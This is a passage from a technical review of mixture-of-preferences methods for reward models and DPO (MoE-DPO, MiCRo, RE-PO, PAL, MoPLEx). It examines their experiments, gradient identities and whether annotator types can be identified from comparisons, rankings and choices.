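The mixture scores higher than plain DPO on sentiment and grammar but lower on informativeness. Learning the weights instead of fixing them adds at most 0.008, about the size of the sampling error. The mixture's informativeness is lower than that of any of its heads. If the system picked one head for each response, the mixture's score would be an average of the heads' scores and couldn't be lower than all of them. Presumably it averaged the heads' predictions at every word instead, which produces text that no single head would generate.

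Bohne and colleagues report the average responsibilities of the three heads as evidence of specialization. These ended near 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, and they describe each as an average over comparisons labeled by the corresponding criterion. If so, the heads had hardly specialized. A responsibility of 0.35, with the other two heads sharing the rest equally, means the head gave the observed choice a probability about 8% higher than they did, for example 0.54 against 0.50. The head that ended at 0.31 predicted its own criterion worse than the others did. However, single comparisons shouldn't be expected to give values near 1, because even a head that predicted every choice perfectly would have a responsibility of 0.5 if the other two guessed.

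The three numbers add up to 1.00, as they would if they were averages over the same data. In that case they are the mixture weights and can't show whether the heads specialize. For example, with three equally common criteria, the heads would average one third each whether they were perfect specialists or identical.

The heads' individual scores are better evidence. Head 1 writes clearly more positive reviews than the others, so the heads do differ. But they don't correspond neatly to separate criteria, since heads 0 and 1 are equally informative and heads 0 and 2 are equally grammatical. A version with three separate copies of GPT-2 gave similar results, though its grammar score is 0.465 in the main results and 0.232 in the appendix. The lower figure is probably correct, since the three copies individually scored between 0.198 and 0.243.

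The MoE-DPO experiment combined the film reviews with 25,000 comparisons based on Amazon book reviews. Bohne and colleagues first trained the gate, a linear classifier, on the true source labels until it could tell film prompts from book prompts about 65% of the time. Plain DPO scored 0.603 for sentiment on films and 0.648 on books. MoE-DPO scored 0.638 and 0.709 with a frozen gate, and 0.639 and 0.734 with a gate that kept learning.

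The gains are well beyond sampling error, but the two groups in this test don't disagree. Both want positive reviews, so a single policy could have satisfied them. The second head may have helped mainly by adding capacity, and a control using two heads with random or constant weights would have helped test this. The gate also had label information, which a method for unlabeled data shouldn't need.

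### MiCRo

Shen and colleagues fit reward models and skip EM altogether. In the first of two stages, they run gradient descent directly on the negative marginal log-likelihood of the comparisons, with weights from a gating network they call a router. They add an entropy term, so the loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sum_k \eta_k(x)\,p_k \;+\; \alpha \sum_k \eta_k(x) \log \eta_k(x), \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

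The second term is lowest when all weights are equal, so it keeps one type from dominating and limits the runaway gate described above. For the prompt with choice probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is lowest when the better type has a weight of 0.68. Without the second term, that weight would go to 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the best weight is 0.88.

The reward models are K linear heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. Training data came from HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated responses on five attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, and from RPR, which covers nine attributes such as clarity, scientific rigor and humor. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings for each attribute into comparisons, removed pairs on which all attributes agreed, and mixed the rest without attribute labels. As in the GPT-2 experiments, a type is a criterion, and the same pair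 of responses can appear with opposite preference labels.

They then tested every head on every attribute and took the best one for each. These best heads averaged 0.921 on RPR and 0.811 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.659 and 0.763 for a single reward model. The prompt-dependent weights improved on a mixture with fixed weights by only 5.5% and 1.1% in relative terms. Choosing heads on the test data favors methods with many heads, but it can't account for much of the gain on RPR. On the clarity test, which has 53 pairs, the best of ten heads guessing at random would score about 0.61, while the best actual head scored 1.00.

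Most of the ten heads favor either plain accuracy over creativity or the reverse, so the mixture did not find ten distinct tastes. On RPR, Head 4 scored 1.00 on clarity, 0.95 on scientific rigor and 0.96 on factual accuracy, but only 0.33 on creativity and 0.28 on linguistic creativity. Head 1 scored 0.09, 0.13 and 0.08 on the first three attributes and 0.86 and 0.90 on the two creativity attributes. If two heads ranked every pair in opposite ways, their accuracies would add up to 1 on each attribute. These two heads come close to this, with sums between 1.04 and 1.24.

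A set of heads is of little use until something chooses between them. In the second stage, the router also receives a text describing what the user wants, and learns from 50 labeled comparisons per attribute, or 250 for HelpSteer2 and 450 for RPR. Its training targets come from Hedge, an online learning algorithm that moves weight toward whichever head predicted best:

$$\text{target}_k \;\propto\; \eta_k(x)\; p_k^{\,1/\tau}.$$

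With $\tau = 1$ this is exactly the E-step. Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which makes the assignment almost hard. If two heads give a choice probabilities of 0.60 and 0.59, the E-step assigns them responsibilities of 0.504 and 0.496, whereas Hedge with $\tau = 0.001$ gives the first a weight about twenty million times that of the second.

| Training data | Test data | Single reward model | Fixed-weight mixture | MiCRo with router |
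|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| RPR | RPR | 0.659 | 0.784 | 0.822 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| preference-700K | RPR | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.811 |

Much of the 16-point gain over a single model on RPR comes from how the training set was built. A single model trained on RPR comparisons with conflicting labels scores much lower on the RPR test than one trained on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary comparisons. MiCRo scores one point higher than the preference-700K model. The fixed-weight mixture's result for RPR training is also doubtful, since its scores on all nine attributes match those for HelpSteer2 training. In a repeat with an 8-billion-parameter model, the fixed-weight mixture trained on RPR scored 0.606, slightly below the single model.

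In the ablations, too few heads reduced accuracy on RPR. Extra heads did little harm in the first stage, but training the router then required more labeled examples. The router is the weaker part of the system. One head judged creativity correctly 90% of the time, but the routed mixture was correct only 63% of the time with 50 labeled comparisons per attribute and 67% with 150, both slightly below the single reward model. When Shen and colleagues instead chose the head weights using 16 labeled test comparisons per attribute, the RPR average rose from 0.822 to 0.897.

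### Is direct gradient descent unstable?

Bohne and colleagues justify the EM machinery by saying that direct optimization of the marginal likelihood makes the gradients highly unstable. MiCRo optimizes it directly. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both methods follow the same gradient, by the identity that links generalized EM to gradient ascent. For a single comparison, the proof takes one line. Write $P = \sum_l \eta_l(x)\,p_l$ for the marginal probability of a choice, and differentiate its logarithm with respect to any parameters of the heads or the gate. Since the derivative of a function is the function times the derivative of its logarithm,

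$$\nabla \log P = \frac{\sum_k \nabla\big(\eta_k(x)\,p_k\big)}{P} = \sum_k \frac{\eta_k(x)\,p_k}{P}\,\nabla \log\big(\eta_k(x)\,p_k\big) = \sum_k \gamma_k\, \nabla \log\big(\eta_k(x)\,p_k\big).$$

The last expression is the gradient of the M-step objective. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, traces the identity to the classical EM literature, where it is called Fisher's identity. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives it for any model with unobserved variables: the gradient for the observed data is the expected gradient for the complete data, given what was observed.

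The two methods therefore differ only in how long they hold the responsibilities fixed. Bohne and colleagues' algorithm recomputes the responsibilities for every small batch before it updates the policies, so apart from the correction factors, its policy gradient is the one they call unstable.

The formula also has no source of exploding gradients. The derivative of $\log P$ with respect to type $k$'s reward gap is $\gamma_k(1-p_k)$, and the sum of these derivatives over types is less than 1, the same limit as for a single Bradley-Terry model. Bohne and colleagues report no run in which direct descent failed.

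MiCRo's first stage shows that direct descent can work, but the problem there is easier because the heads are linear, the network is frozen, and an entropy term steadies the weights. In the second stage, Shen and colleagues freeze the target weights for a whole epoch, which they say is to stabilize training. They had a particular reason to do this, because $\tau$ is so small that a tiny change in a head's weight or prediction can move a target from one head to another.

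Holding responsibilities fixed can also help because it allows a full M-step. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026) shows that a full EM step is approximately the marginal gradient multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that measures how sensitive the complete-data model is to each parameter. EM therefore takes long steps in directions where the likelihood is flat, which plain gradient descent doesn't. In the small experiments in *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM* (Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi, 2024), EM converged faster than gradient descent and reached higher accuracy. With language models, nobody solves the M-step exactly, and optimizers such as AdamW already rescale the gradient, so the advantage may be much smaller.

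The identity also reveals a weakness that both methods share. For a Bradley-Terry type, the push on the reward gap can be rewritten as

$$\gamma_k(1-p_k) = \frac{\eta_k(x)\,p_k(1-p_k)}{P}.$$

The factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ is the same for gaps of +0.5 and −0.5, so two equally weighted types with those gaps get the same push toward the observed choice. The type with the positive gap has the higher responsibility but the smaller error, and the two effects cancel. They don't cancel when types are assigned per annotator. If an annotator makes five choices, each with a gap of +0.5 under type 1 and −0.5 under type 2, each choice pushes type 1 about seven times as hard as type 2. Early in training, when all gaps are small, single comparisons therefore do little to make the types differ, and most of the difference has to come from the gate. This could be why the GPT-2 heads' responsibilities stayed so close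 to one third.

### Mixed membership

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, one that chooses the shorter response 90% of the time and one that chooses it 10% of the time. If an annotator chose the shorter response in 60 of 100 comparisons, soft assignment at the annotator level gives odds of $9^{20}$ to one that they belong to the first type, even though that type would be expected to choose it 90 times. Responsibilities measure uncertainty about which single type an annotator belongs to, and this uncertainty disappears as comparisons accumulate, even when no type fits.

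Prompt-dependent weights don't fix this, because everyone who gets the same prompt also gets the same weights. What would fit this person is *mixed membership*, in which each annotator has personal proportions $\lambda_{i1}, \dots, \lambda_{iK}$ and draws a type from them anew for each comparison. If the proportions come from a distribution $F$ over the population, the likelihood is

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \int \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_{ik}\, p_k(i,j)\; dF(\lambda_i).$$

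The annotator in the example has a proportion of 0.625 for the first type, since $0.625 \times 0.9 + 0.375 \times 0.1 = 0.6$. The formula reduces to the annotator-level likelihood if every annotator puts all the weight on one type, and to the comparison-level likelihood if all annotators have the same proportions. Other distributions fall in between. If annotators' proportions for the minority type in the 80/20 population follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8, which has a mean of 0.2, the probability of three B choices out of three is 0.074, compared with 0.147 under the annotator-level likelihood and 0.018 under the comparison-level one.

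This model is older than its use with language models. *A Topic Modeling Approach to Ranking* (2014) describes each user's comparisons as a probabilistic mixture of a few rankings shared by the whole population. In *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons*, Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015) let each shared component be a noisy version of a reference ranking. Both papers borrow from topic models, treating users as documents and comparisons as words. The 2014 method recovers the rankings as the number of users grows, even if each user makes only a small fixed number of comparisons. However, it assumes a fixed list of items that recur across users, and language model responses do not form such a list.

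Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, brought personal proportions to reward models for text and images. Each user is a weighted combination of K prototypes, but PAL mixes the prototypes inside the reward, not across probabilities. In its version with prompt-dependent prototypes, and with a logistic choice rule, the probability of a choice is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k \lambda_{ik}\, d_k\Big) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_k \lambda_{ik}\,\sigma(d_k),$$

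where $d_k$ is prototype $k$'s reward gap. Suppose a user weights two prototypes equally, and their gaps are 10 and −1. Mixed membership gives a probability of 0.63, because the user follows the second prototype half the time and then usually chooses the other response. PAL gives 0.99, because the user weighs both considerations at once and the strong one wins. PAL seems the better description of someone who cares about both accuracy and brevity, and mixed membership of someone whose criterion changes from one task to the next.

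PAL also has no unobserved type to infer, so it needs no E-step. Gradient descent fits the prototypes and everyone's weights together, and a new user needs only a new weight vector. On image comparisons to which Chen and colleagues had added two groups with opposite tastes in color filters, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. On the Reddit summarization data, to which they added no such groups, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They attribute the lack of a clear improvement to the way the data was collected, since workers had strict instructions and were kept on only if they agreed well enough with the researchers. In their simulations, extra prototypes lowered accuracy when each user had made too few comparisons.

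### A reward and its negative

The two opposed heads in MiCRo come close to a special case in which a mixture of types and a single type with labeling errors are the same model. Let the second type's reward be the negative of the first's. If the first type prefers the chosen response with probability $\sigma(d)$, the second does so with probability $\sigma(-d) = 1 - \sigma(d)$. With a type for each comparison and a fixed weight $\eta$ for the first type, the marginal probability is

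$$P = \eta\,\sigma(d) + (1-\eta)\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

This is also the probability of the recorded label if everyone has the same reward function and someone swaps the two responses by mistake in a fraction $1-\eta$ of the comparisons. The two accounts give every possible dataset the same probability, so no amount of data can show whether, for example, a fifth of the judgements come from people with the opposite taste or a fifth of the labels are wrong.

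*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR in 2026, builds a training method on the second account. The unobserved variable is whether a label is correct, and $\eta$ is the annotator's reliability. The E-step computes the probability $c$ that the label is correct, which equals the responsibility of the first type. The M-step trains one policy on the observed label with weight $c$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-c$, and moves each annotator's reliability toward the average $c$ of their labels. A mixture method would fit the same likelihood but keep two policies, one for each taste, whereas RE-PO keeps one and discards the other as error.

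The likelihood doesn't determine which of the two to keep, because replacing $\eta$ by $1-\eta$ and the reward by its negative leaves $P$ unchanged. Cao and colleagues start reliabilities between 0.5 and 1, usually at 0.9, and begin with instruction-tuned models that already have sensible preferences. They prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, but only when the policy already matches the error-free preferences perfectly, which assumes it is already known which taste is correct.

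When $c$ is near zero and the annotator's estimated reliability $\eta$ is above 0.5, RE-PO pushes the policy only weakly toward the observed label. The RE-PO paper says that training pushes toward the reversed label when $c$ is near zero, but by the gradient identity, the push on the reward gap is $c - \sigma(d)$, which is positive whenever $\eta$ is above 0.5. For example, with a reliability of 0.9 and a label to which the policy gives a probability of 0.01, $c$ is 0.083 and the push toward the observed label is 0.07, compared with 0.99 in ordinary DPO. RE-PO reverses labels only if $\eta$ falls below 0.5.

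When the data include annotator identifiers, RE-PO gives each annotator their own reliability, and the model is mixed membership with two opposite types. An annotator who guesses has a reliability of 0.5, while one with consistently opposite tastes has a reliability near 0. Aczel and colleagues' model of careless raters doesn't distinguish between the two, because raters in that model at worst guess at random, so their reliability never falls below 0.5. RE-PO can detect an annotator with opposite tastes, but it then treats their choices as evidence for the responses they rejected.

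On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a system's answers with reference answers, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral 7B from 28.5% to 35.5%. That result used an initial reliability of 0.9; initial values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave about 31%. This experiment's training data had no annotator identifiers, so all labels shared one reliability. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B.

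The benchmark applies one judge's standard to every answer, so these gains show that discounting unusual labels brings a policy closer to that standard, but not whether the discounted labels were mistakes. On MultiPref, most annotators ended up with high reliability values, but a sizable minority had low ones. Since verbosity contributes to many of the disagreements in this dataset, some of that minority may simply prefer shorter answers.

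## Whether comparisons can reveal the types

Two different populations can produce the same comparisons, as happened with annotators of opposite tastes and annotators who mislabel. No algorithm can then tell which population produced them. A mixture is *identifiable* if only one set of types and weights could have produced the observed distribution of data. This definition assumes unlimited data and computing power. If a method fails on an identifiable mixture, more comparisons or a better starting point may help, but neither would help if the mixture is unidentifiable.

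Swapping the names of type 1 and type 2, or adding a constant to all of one type's rewards for a prompt, changes nothing of interest, so neither ambiguity counts against a model's identifiability. Many results concern a weaker property, *generic identifiability*, which allows exceptions as long as parameters drawn at random would hit one with probability zero.

### One comparison per annotator

Chidambaram and colleagues study the simplest reward functions, $r(x,y) = w^\top \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a known list of features and the vector $w$ holds a person's weight for each feature. Suppose half the population has the vector $w$ and the other half has $-w$, and each person makes one comparison. This is the earlier case of a reward and its negative, now with equal weights. If $\delta$ is the difference between the features of A and B, then A wins with probability

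$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(w^\top\delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-w^\top\delta) = \tfrac12$$

for every pair of responses. A population split evenly between people who love long answers and people who hate them therefore looks the same as one in which everybody flips a coin, however many people take part.

Uneven splits have the same problem. If 60% of a population have the vector $w$ and 40% have $-w$, A wins at a rate of $0.4 + 0.2\,\sigma(w^\top\delta)$. A population in which 20% have the vector $w$ and 80% are indifferent gives the same rate for every pair. Each person with $-w$ cancels out one with $w$, so comparisons reveal only the difference between the two groups' shares.

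But types cancel only when they are exact opposites. If no type's reward is the negative of another's and no type is indifferent, a finite mixture with linear rewards can be recovered even from one comparison per person, provided the responses vary enough. This is because logistic curves with different slopes are linearly independent, so no other combination of types produces the same win rates.

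*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for tables of strengths. Two Bradley-Terry types over at least five items are generically identifiable from anonymous pairs, even when the mixture weight is unknown. Counting unknowns and equations makes the threshold of five plausible. With $n$ items, each type has $n-1$ free strengths, so the two types and the weight give $2n-1$ unknowns. The data supply one win rate per pair, or $n(n-1)/2$ in total. Four items give six rates for seven unknowns, and five items give ten rates for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so the proof counts the solutions in one well-behaved case by computer, then uses algebraic geometry to show that almost all other cases have the same number.

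Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that binary comparisons are insufficient for learning diverse preferences, regardless of the size of the dataset. This is correct for opposed types, and also if preferences may follow any distribution, but it is too strong for a typical mixture of two types.

Saravanan and colleagues extend their impossibility result for anonymous choices to any finite number of questions, but only for two populations with the same choice rates on every question. The Bradley-Terry structure makes such matches rare because each item's strength affects several pairs. Language model data have little of this structure on their own because most responses appear in only one comparison. Identifying the types then depends on a reward function that is shared across prompts and that the network can learn.

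Generic identifiability is also of little practical help when the parameters are close to an exception. Suppose two equally common types have reward gaps of +2 and −1.8 for some pair. The pooled win rate is 51.1%, and distinguishing it from 50% at two standard errors takes nearly 8,000 anonymous comparisons. If each annotator judges the pair twice, about 14 annotators are enough, because the two answers agree 77% of the time instead of 50%.

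### Two or more comparisons per annotator

If two equally common types choose A over B with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, one comparison per person gives A a 50% win rate, the same as if everyone were indifferent. But if each person judges the pair twice, their two answers agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, compared with 0.5 if everyone were indifferent.

Two judgements per person can show that people differ, but not how they differ. If 36% of people chose A with probability 0.9 and the other 64% with probability 0.275, A would still win half the time, and two judgements by the same person would still agree 68% of the time. A third judgement separates the two populations, because three A choices in a row occur 26.0% of the time in the first and 27.6% in the second.

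If each person judges one question $m$ times, the answers reveal the population averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^m$, where $p$ is a person's probability of choosing A. K types have K such probabilities and K − 1 free weights, so determining them takes 2K − 1 judgements per person, or three for two types and seven for four. An annotator can also supply this kind of information by judging different questions once each. Zhang and colleagues note that one line of earlier identifiability proofs relies on at least three comparisons known to come from the same type.

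Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous preference model with at least two types, no method can learn even the ranking of responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons. This affects developers who want one policy for everybody, who may need only the average reward and not the types. They also prove that no M-estimator (a method that minimizes an average loss) can consistently estimate how much the reward gap varies between people.

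Two linked judgements provide an approximate way around this. Let $J_1$ be the probability that the same person chooses A twice, and $J_2$ the probability that they choose A and then B. The overall win rate is $J_1 + J_2$, so the variance of individual win rates is $J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2$. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap turns this into a variance of reward gaps:

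$$V = \frac{J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar d)^2}.$$

In the example, $J_1 = 0.34$ and $J_2 = 0.16$, so $V = 0.09/0.0625 = 1.44$. The true gaps are ±1.39, with a variance of 1.92, so $V$ is too low. The error comes from approximating the logistic curve with a straight line. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the joint probabilities and use $V$ to correct the DPO loss. In a small simulation with three types, the correction moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average reward.

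Shirali and colleagues also consider the most favorable case, in which a member of every type labels every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of everyone choosing A versus everyone choosing B are $\exp(\sum_u d_u)$, where $d_u$ is type $u$'s reward gap. A loss that uses only unanimous pairs can therefore recover the average reward, but with two types that choose A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, it discards 68% of the pairs. They prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that trains the policy directly must discard the pairs on which types disagree. The alternative is to fit a reward model for each type and average them.

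How many repeated judgements the average requires is the subject of Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* They rank AI models by average utility across users and tasks, and ask the same user to compare the same two models on the same task $d$ times. Their solution starts from a series for the reward gap:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

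Since $p^k$ is the probability that $k$ given judgements all favor A, $d$ judgements give an unbiased estimate of the sum of the first $d$ terms. For $p = 0.8$, the true gap is 1.39. The first term is 0.60, the first five sum to 1.24, and the first ten sum to 1.36.

This can correct the wrong sign in the earlier example, where 70% of people prefer an option by a gap of 1 and 30% oppose it by a gap of 10. With up to three judgements per person, the expected estimate of the average gap is still slightly positive. It turns negative at four judgements and reaches −0.18 at ten. The true average is −2.3, so the estimate converges slowly when preferences are this extreme.

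Aiyer and Shao assume bounded utilities, for which the neglected terms shrink exponentially. If the closest two models differ by $\Delta$ in average utility, on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ judgements per user and task are enough. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this order. Averaging ordinary maximum-likelihood estimates, restricted to the allowed range, can require on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ judgements. The repeated judgements must also be independent, which is doubtful for a person who remembers the first answer. Existing data rarely come close to meeting either condition. Aiyer and Shao point out that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user across all their prompts.

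With many varied comparisons from one person, it is possible to recover that person's own preference vector. Chidambaram and colleagues state the condition as a lemma. Each comparison gives one linear equation,

$$w^\top\big(\psi(x,y_1) - \psi(x,y_2)\big) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the person's probability of choosing $y_1$. If the matrix of feature differences has full rank, the equations have one solution.

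A reward model with 4,096 features would need at least 4,096 comparisons from every annotator. Even that is too few in practice, because the equations contain probabilities and each comparison yields only a choice. Estimating a single probability of 0.7 to within ten percentage points takes about 80 repetitions of the same comparison. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the number of comparisons needed grows without limit as reward models become richer. But the lemma concerns full personalization. If people really fall into K types, the comparisons from all members of a type can be pooled to estimate its vector, and each person needs only enough comparisons to identify which of the K types is theirs.

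### One choice among three

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a different remedy, showing each person three responses and asking for the best. They rely on a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues from the econometrics of consumer choice. By this theorem, when the vector $w$ varies from person to person, one choice per person from at least three options is enough to determine the whole distribution of $w$, given infinitely many people and some conditions.

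A short calculation shows why the third option matters. Let $z$ be a person's reward for A and let the other options have a reward of zero. The probability of choosing A is

$$\frac{e^z}{e^z+1} = \frac12 + \frac{z}{4} - \frac{z^3}{48} + \cdots \qquad\text{from two options, and}$$

$$\frac{e^z}{e^z+2} = \frac13 + \frac{2z}{9} + \frac{z^2}{27} - \frac{z^3}{81} + \cdots \qquad\text{from three.}$$

Averaging over the population replaces each power of $z$ by its average. The first series has no even powers, so pairs give no information about the average of $z^2$, which distinguishes an evenly opposed population from an indifferent one. The second series includes every power, so the choice rates depend on all the averages.

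Suppose half the population gives A a reward of 2, the other half gives it −2, and everyone gives the other responses 0. A then wins 50% of pairs and 42.5% of choices among three, compared with 50% and 33.3% if everyone were indifferent. The three-way rate is higher because people who love A still choose it most of the time, while the rate among people who hate it cannot fall below zero. One such rate proves little by itself, since it could also be 42.5% if everyone mildly liked A. The theorem uses how the rates change across many different sets of responses.

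The conditions are as follows:

- The averages of the powers of $w$ must be finite and must not grow too fast, so that together they determine the distribution. This always holds for a finite number of types.
- The features must be able to take every value in some region around zero. Responses must therefore vary in each feature separately, and some must be nearly identical.
- The features people see must be independent of their preferences. This extends EM-DPO's assumption about prompts to the responses as well.
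- There must be at least three options.

The second condition is hard to meet with text, since no dataset fills a region that has thousands of dimensions. The theorem also covers only linear rewards, and Chidambaram and colleagues list other reward functions as an open question. Even when the theorem applies, it concerns the distribution of tastes in the population, so a single choice may leave a person's type uncertain.

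For finite tables of items, triples have a smaller advantage over pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that two types are generically identifiable from choices among three items when there are at least four items in total, compared with five for pairs.

### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested triples on a simulated population designed so that pairs would fail to reveal the types. They took 990 short self-descriptions, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. The first simulated personality favored phrases expressing openness, extraversion and emotional stability. The second had exactly the opposite vector, and the third favored conscientiousness and agreeableness. The three personalities made up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, respectively, and each user made one choice. The table gives the accuracy for each personality.

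| Method | First | Second (opposite) | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| k-means, then DPO, pairs | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| k-means, then DPO, triples | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| EM-DPO, triples | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| DPO with true labels | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

The results for pairs are close to what the theory predicts. The two opposed personalities cancel out, so the data look as if 60% of people chose at random and the rest had the third personality. Plain DPO and EM-DPO both learned something about the third personality and little about the other two.

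With triples, EM-DPO's accuracy rose by 6.9 points for the first personality and 3.4 for the second, and fell by 1.7 for the third. If each figure again comes from 256 evaluation examples, the largest change is about 1.6 standard errors. Some of the gain is probably unrelated to identifiability, because a choice among three carries more information than a choice between two. The k-means baseline also improved with triples, by about 1.5 points on the opposed personalities.

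Adding up the accuracies for the two opposed personalities gives a better measure of separation. Because their tastes are opposed, a single policy should have a sum of about 1. Plain DPO's sum is 1.04, EM-DPO's is 1.07 with pairs and 1.17 with triples, and the policies trained on true labels reach 1.53. Part of any excess over 1 comes from scoring each personality on the best policy available. EM-DPO with triples separates the personalities a little, but it is still much closer to no separation than to the separation achieved by training on true labels.

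### How long a ranking has to be

A ranking links several comparisons by the same person, so it can partly substitute for an annotator identifier. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of K types is not identifiable from rankings of $m$ items if $m \le 2K-1$. This bound is exact for two types, since four items are enough, and they conjecture that it is also exact for more types.

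Zhao and colleagues prove the negative result by constructing types that rate all items equally except the first, and differ only in how much they like that one. The probability of a ranking then depends only on where the first item lands, so each type can be represented as a vector of $m$ probabilities. If $m$ is smaller than 2K, the vectors for 2K such types must be linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Zhao and colleagues show that the weights can be chosen so that K are positive and K are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures of K types with the same distribution over rankings.

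These constructed types are unusual, and the generic result is much more favorable. For $m \geq 6$ items, K types are generically identifiable if K is at most $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$, which is 2 for six items, 6 for eight and 24 for ten. Zhao and colleagues warn that neither positive result covers the four voting blocs that Gormley and Murphy fitted to an Irish election with five candidates. A different set of blocs might fit those votes equally well.

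Complete rankings aren't always necessary to identify the types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that two types over four or more items are identifiable from each person's top three, or from top-two rankings combined with pairwise comparisons. Choices from sets of two, three and four items are also enough, as are rankings of four items.

### The MoPLEx method

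*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the bound to language models. Its opening example has two populations of annotators ranking four responses. In the first, half the annotators rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. For any three of the responses, both populations produce the same mix of rankings, so we can distinguish the populations from rankings of four responses but not from rankings of three.

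The example depends on the answers being both noiseless and anonymous. With noisy answers and strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 from first to last place, A beats C 80% of the time in the first population and 78% in the second. Annotators who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, but prefer D to C in the second. Linking these two comparisons to the same annotator can therefore distinguish the populations, even though anonymous rankings of three items cannot.

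The bound does not rule out all mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, because Zhao and colleagues' $m$ is the total number of items. Li and colleagues use $m$ for the number of responses in each ranking, which is 2 for pairs, and with that definition the bound would seem to rule out every such mixture. Zhang and colleagues proved that two types are generically identifiable when the pairs come from a larger set of items.

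MoPLEx lengthens the rankings artificially. For each prompt, the base language model generates additional responses, which the method places below all the ranked ones without ordering them. If $s_c(y) = e^{r_c(x,y)}$ is the strength of a response for type $c$, and $Z_c$ is the total strength of the added responses, the probability of ranking the original responses as $y_1, \dots, y_m$ is

$$P_c = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \frac{s_c(y_t)}{\sum_{l=t}^{m} s_c(y_l) + Z_c}.$$

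The rest is standard EM with soft assignment, and each ranking gets its own responsibilities. The rewards are DPO's implicit rewards, and each type has its own small set of trainable weights on top of the base model. An approximation reduces the computation needed to score the added responses.

Li and colleagues support the last-place assumption by scoring the added responses with ranking models trained on each criterion. Over 81% scored below the existing responses, and none reached the top two. But no annotator has judged the added responses, and the base model generates them without knowing who made the ranking, so they can't supply information about the annotator's taste. If two mixtures give every original ranking the same probability, adding such responses to each ranking doesn't change that. The same conclusion also follows from the formula, because every factor gets larger as $Z_c$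 shrinks. A flexible enough model therefore fits best by giving the added responses almost no strength, which turns the formula back into the ordinary Plackett-Luce model.

Li and colleagues state that K types become identifiable when at least K responses with distinct scores are added. Their proposition covers rankings in which any response can come first, but in their data the added responses always come last. The proof also has a gap, because it needs 2K rows of a matrix to be linearly independent but assumes in one of its two cases that K − 1 of them are linear combinations of two others. The rows then have rank at most K + 1, which is less than 2K when there are two or more types.

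### A direct comparison of the methods

Li and colleagues compared MoPLEx with the three main earlier methods on two datasets. UltraFeedback has rankings of four responses by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. They trained on 3,612 rankings and tested on 452, all from a subset where these criteria disagreed. PERSONA has comparisons from twelve simulated demographic profiles, and they trained on 1,905 of these comparisons and tested on 258. All methods used the same base model, Qwen-3-0.6B.

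In the table, clustering accuracy is the percentage of test rankings assigned to the correct criterion or profile. Ranking accuracy is the percentage of pairs that the assigned type's model orders correctly.

| Method | Clustering, UltraFeedback | Clustering, PERSONA | Ranking, UltraFeedback | Ranking, PERSONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 58.2 | 57.7 |
| MiCRo | 26.6 | 19.6 | 57.7 | 53.2 |
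| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2 | 18.4 | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| EM-DPO | 26.9 | 18.3 | 59.3 | 49.6 |
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 57.1 | 75.0 | 76.4 |

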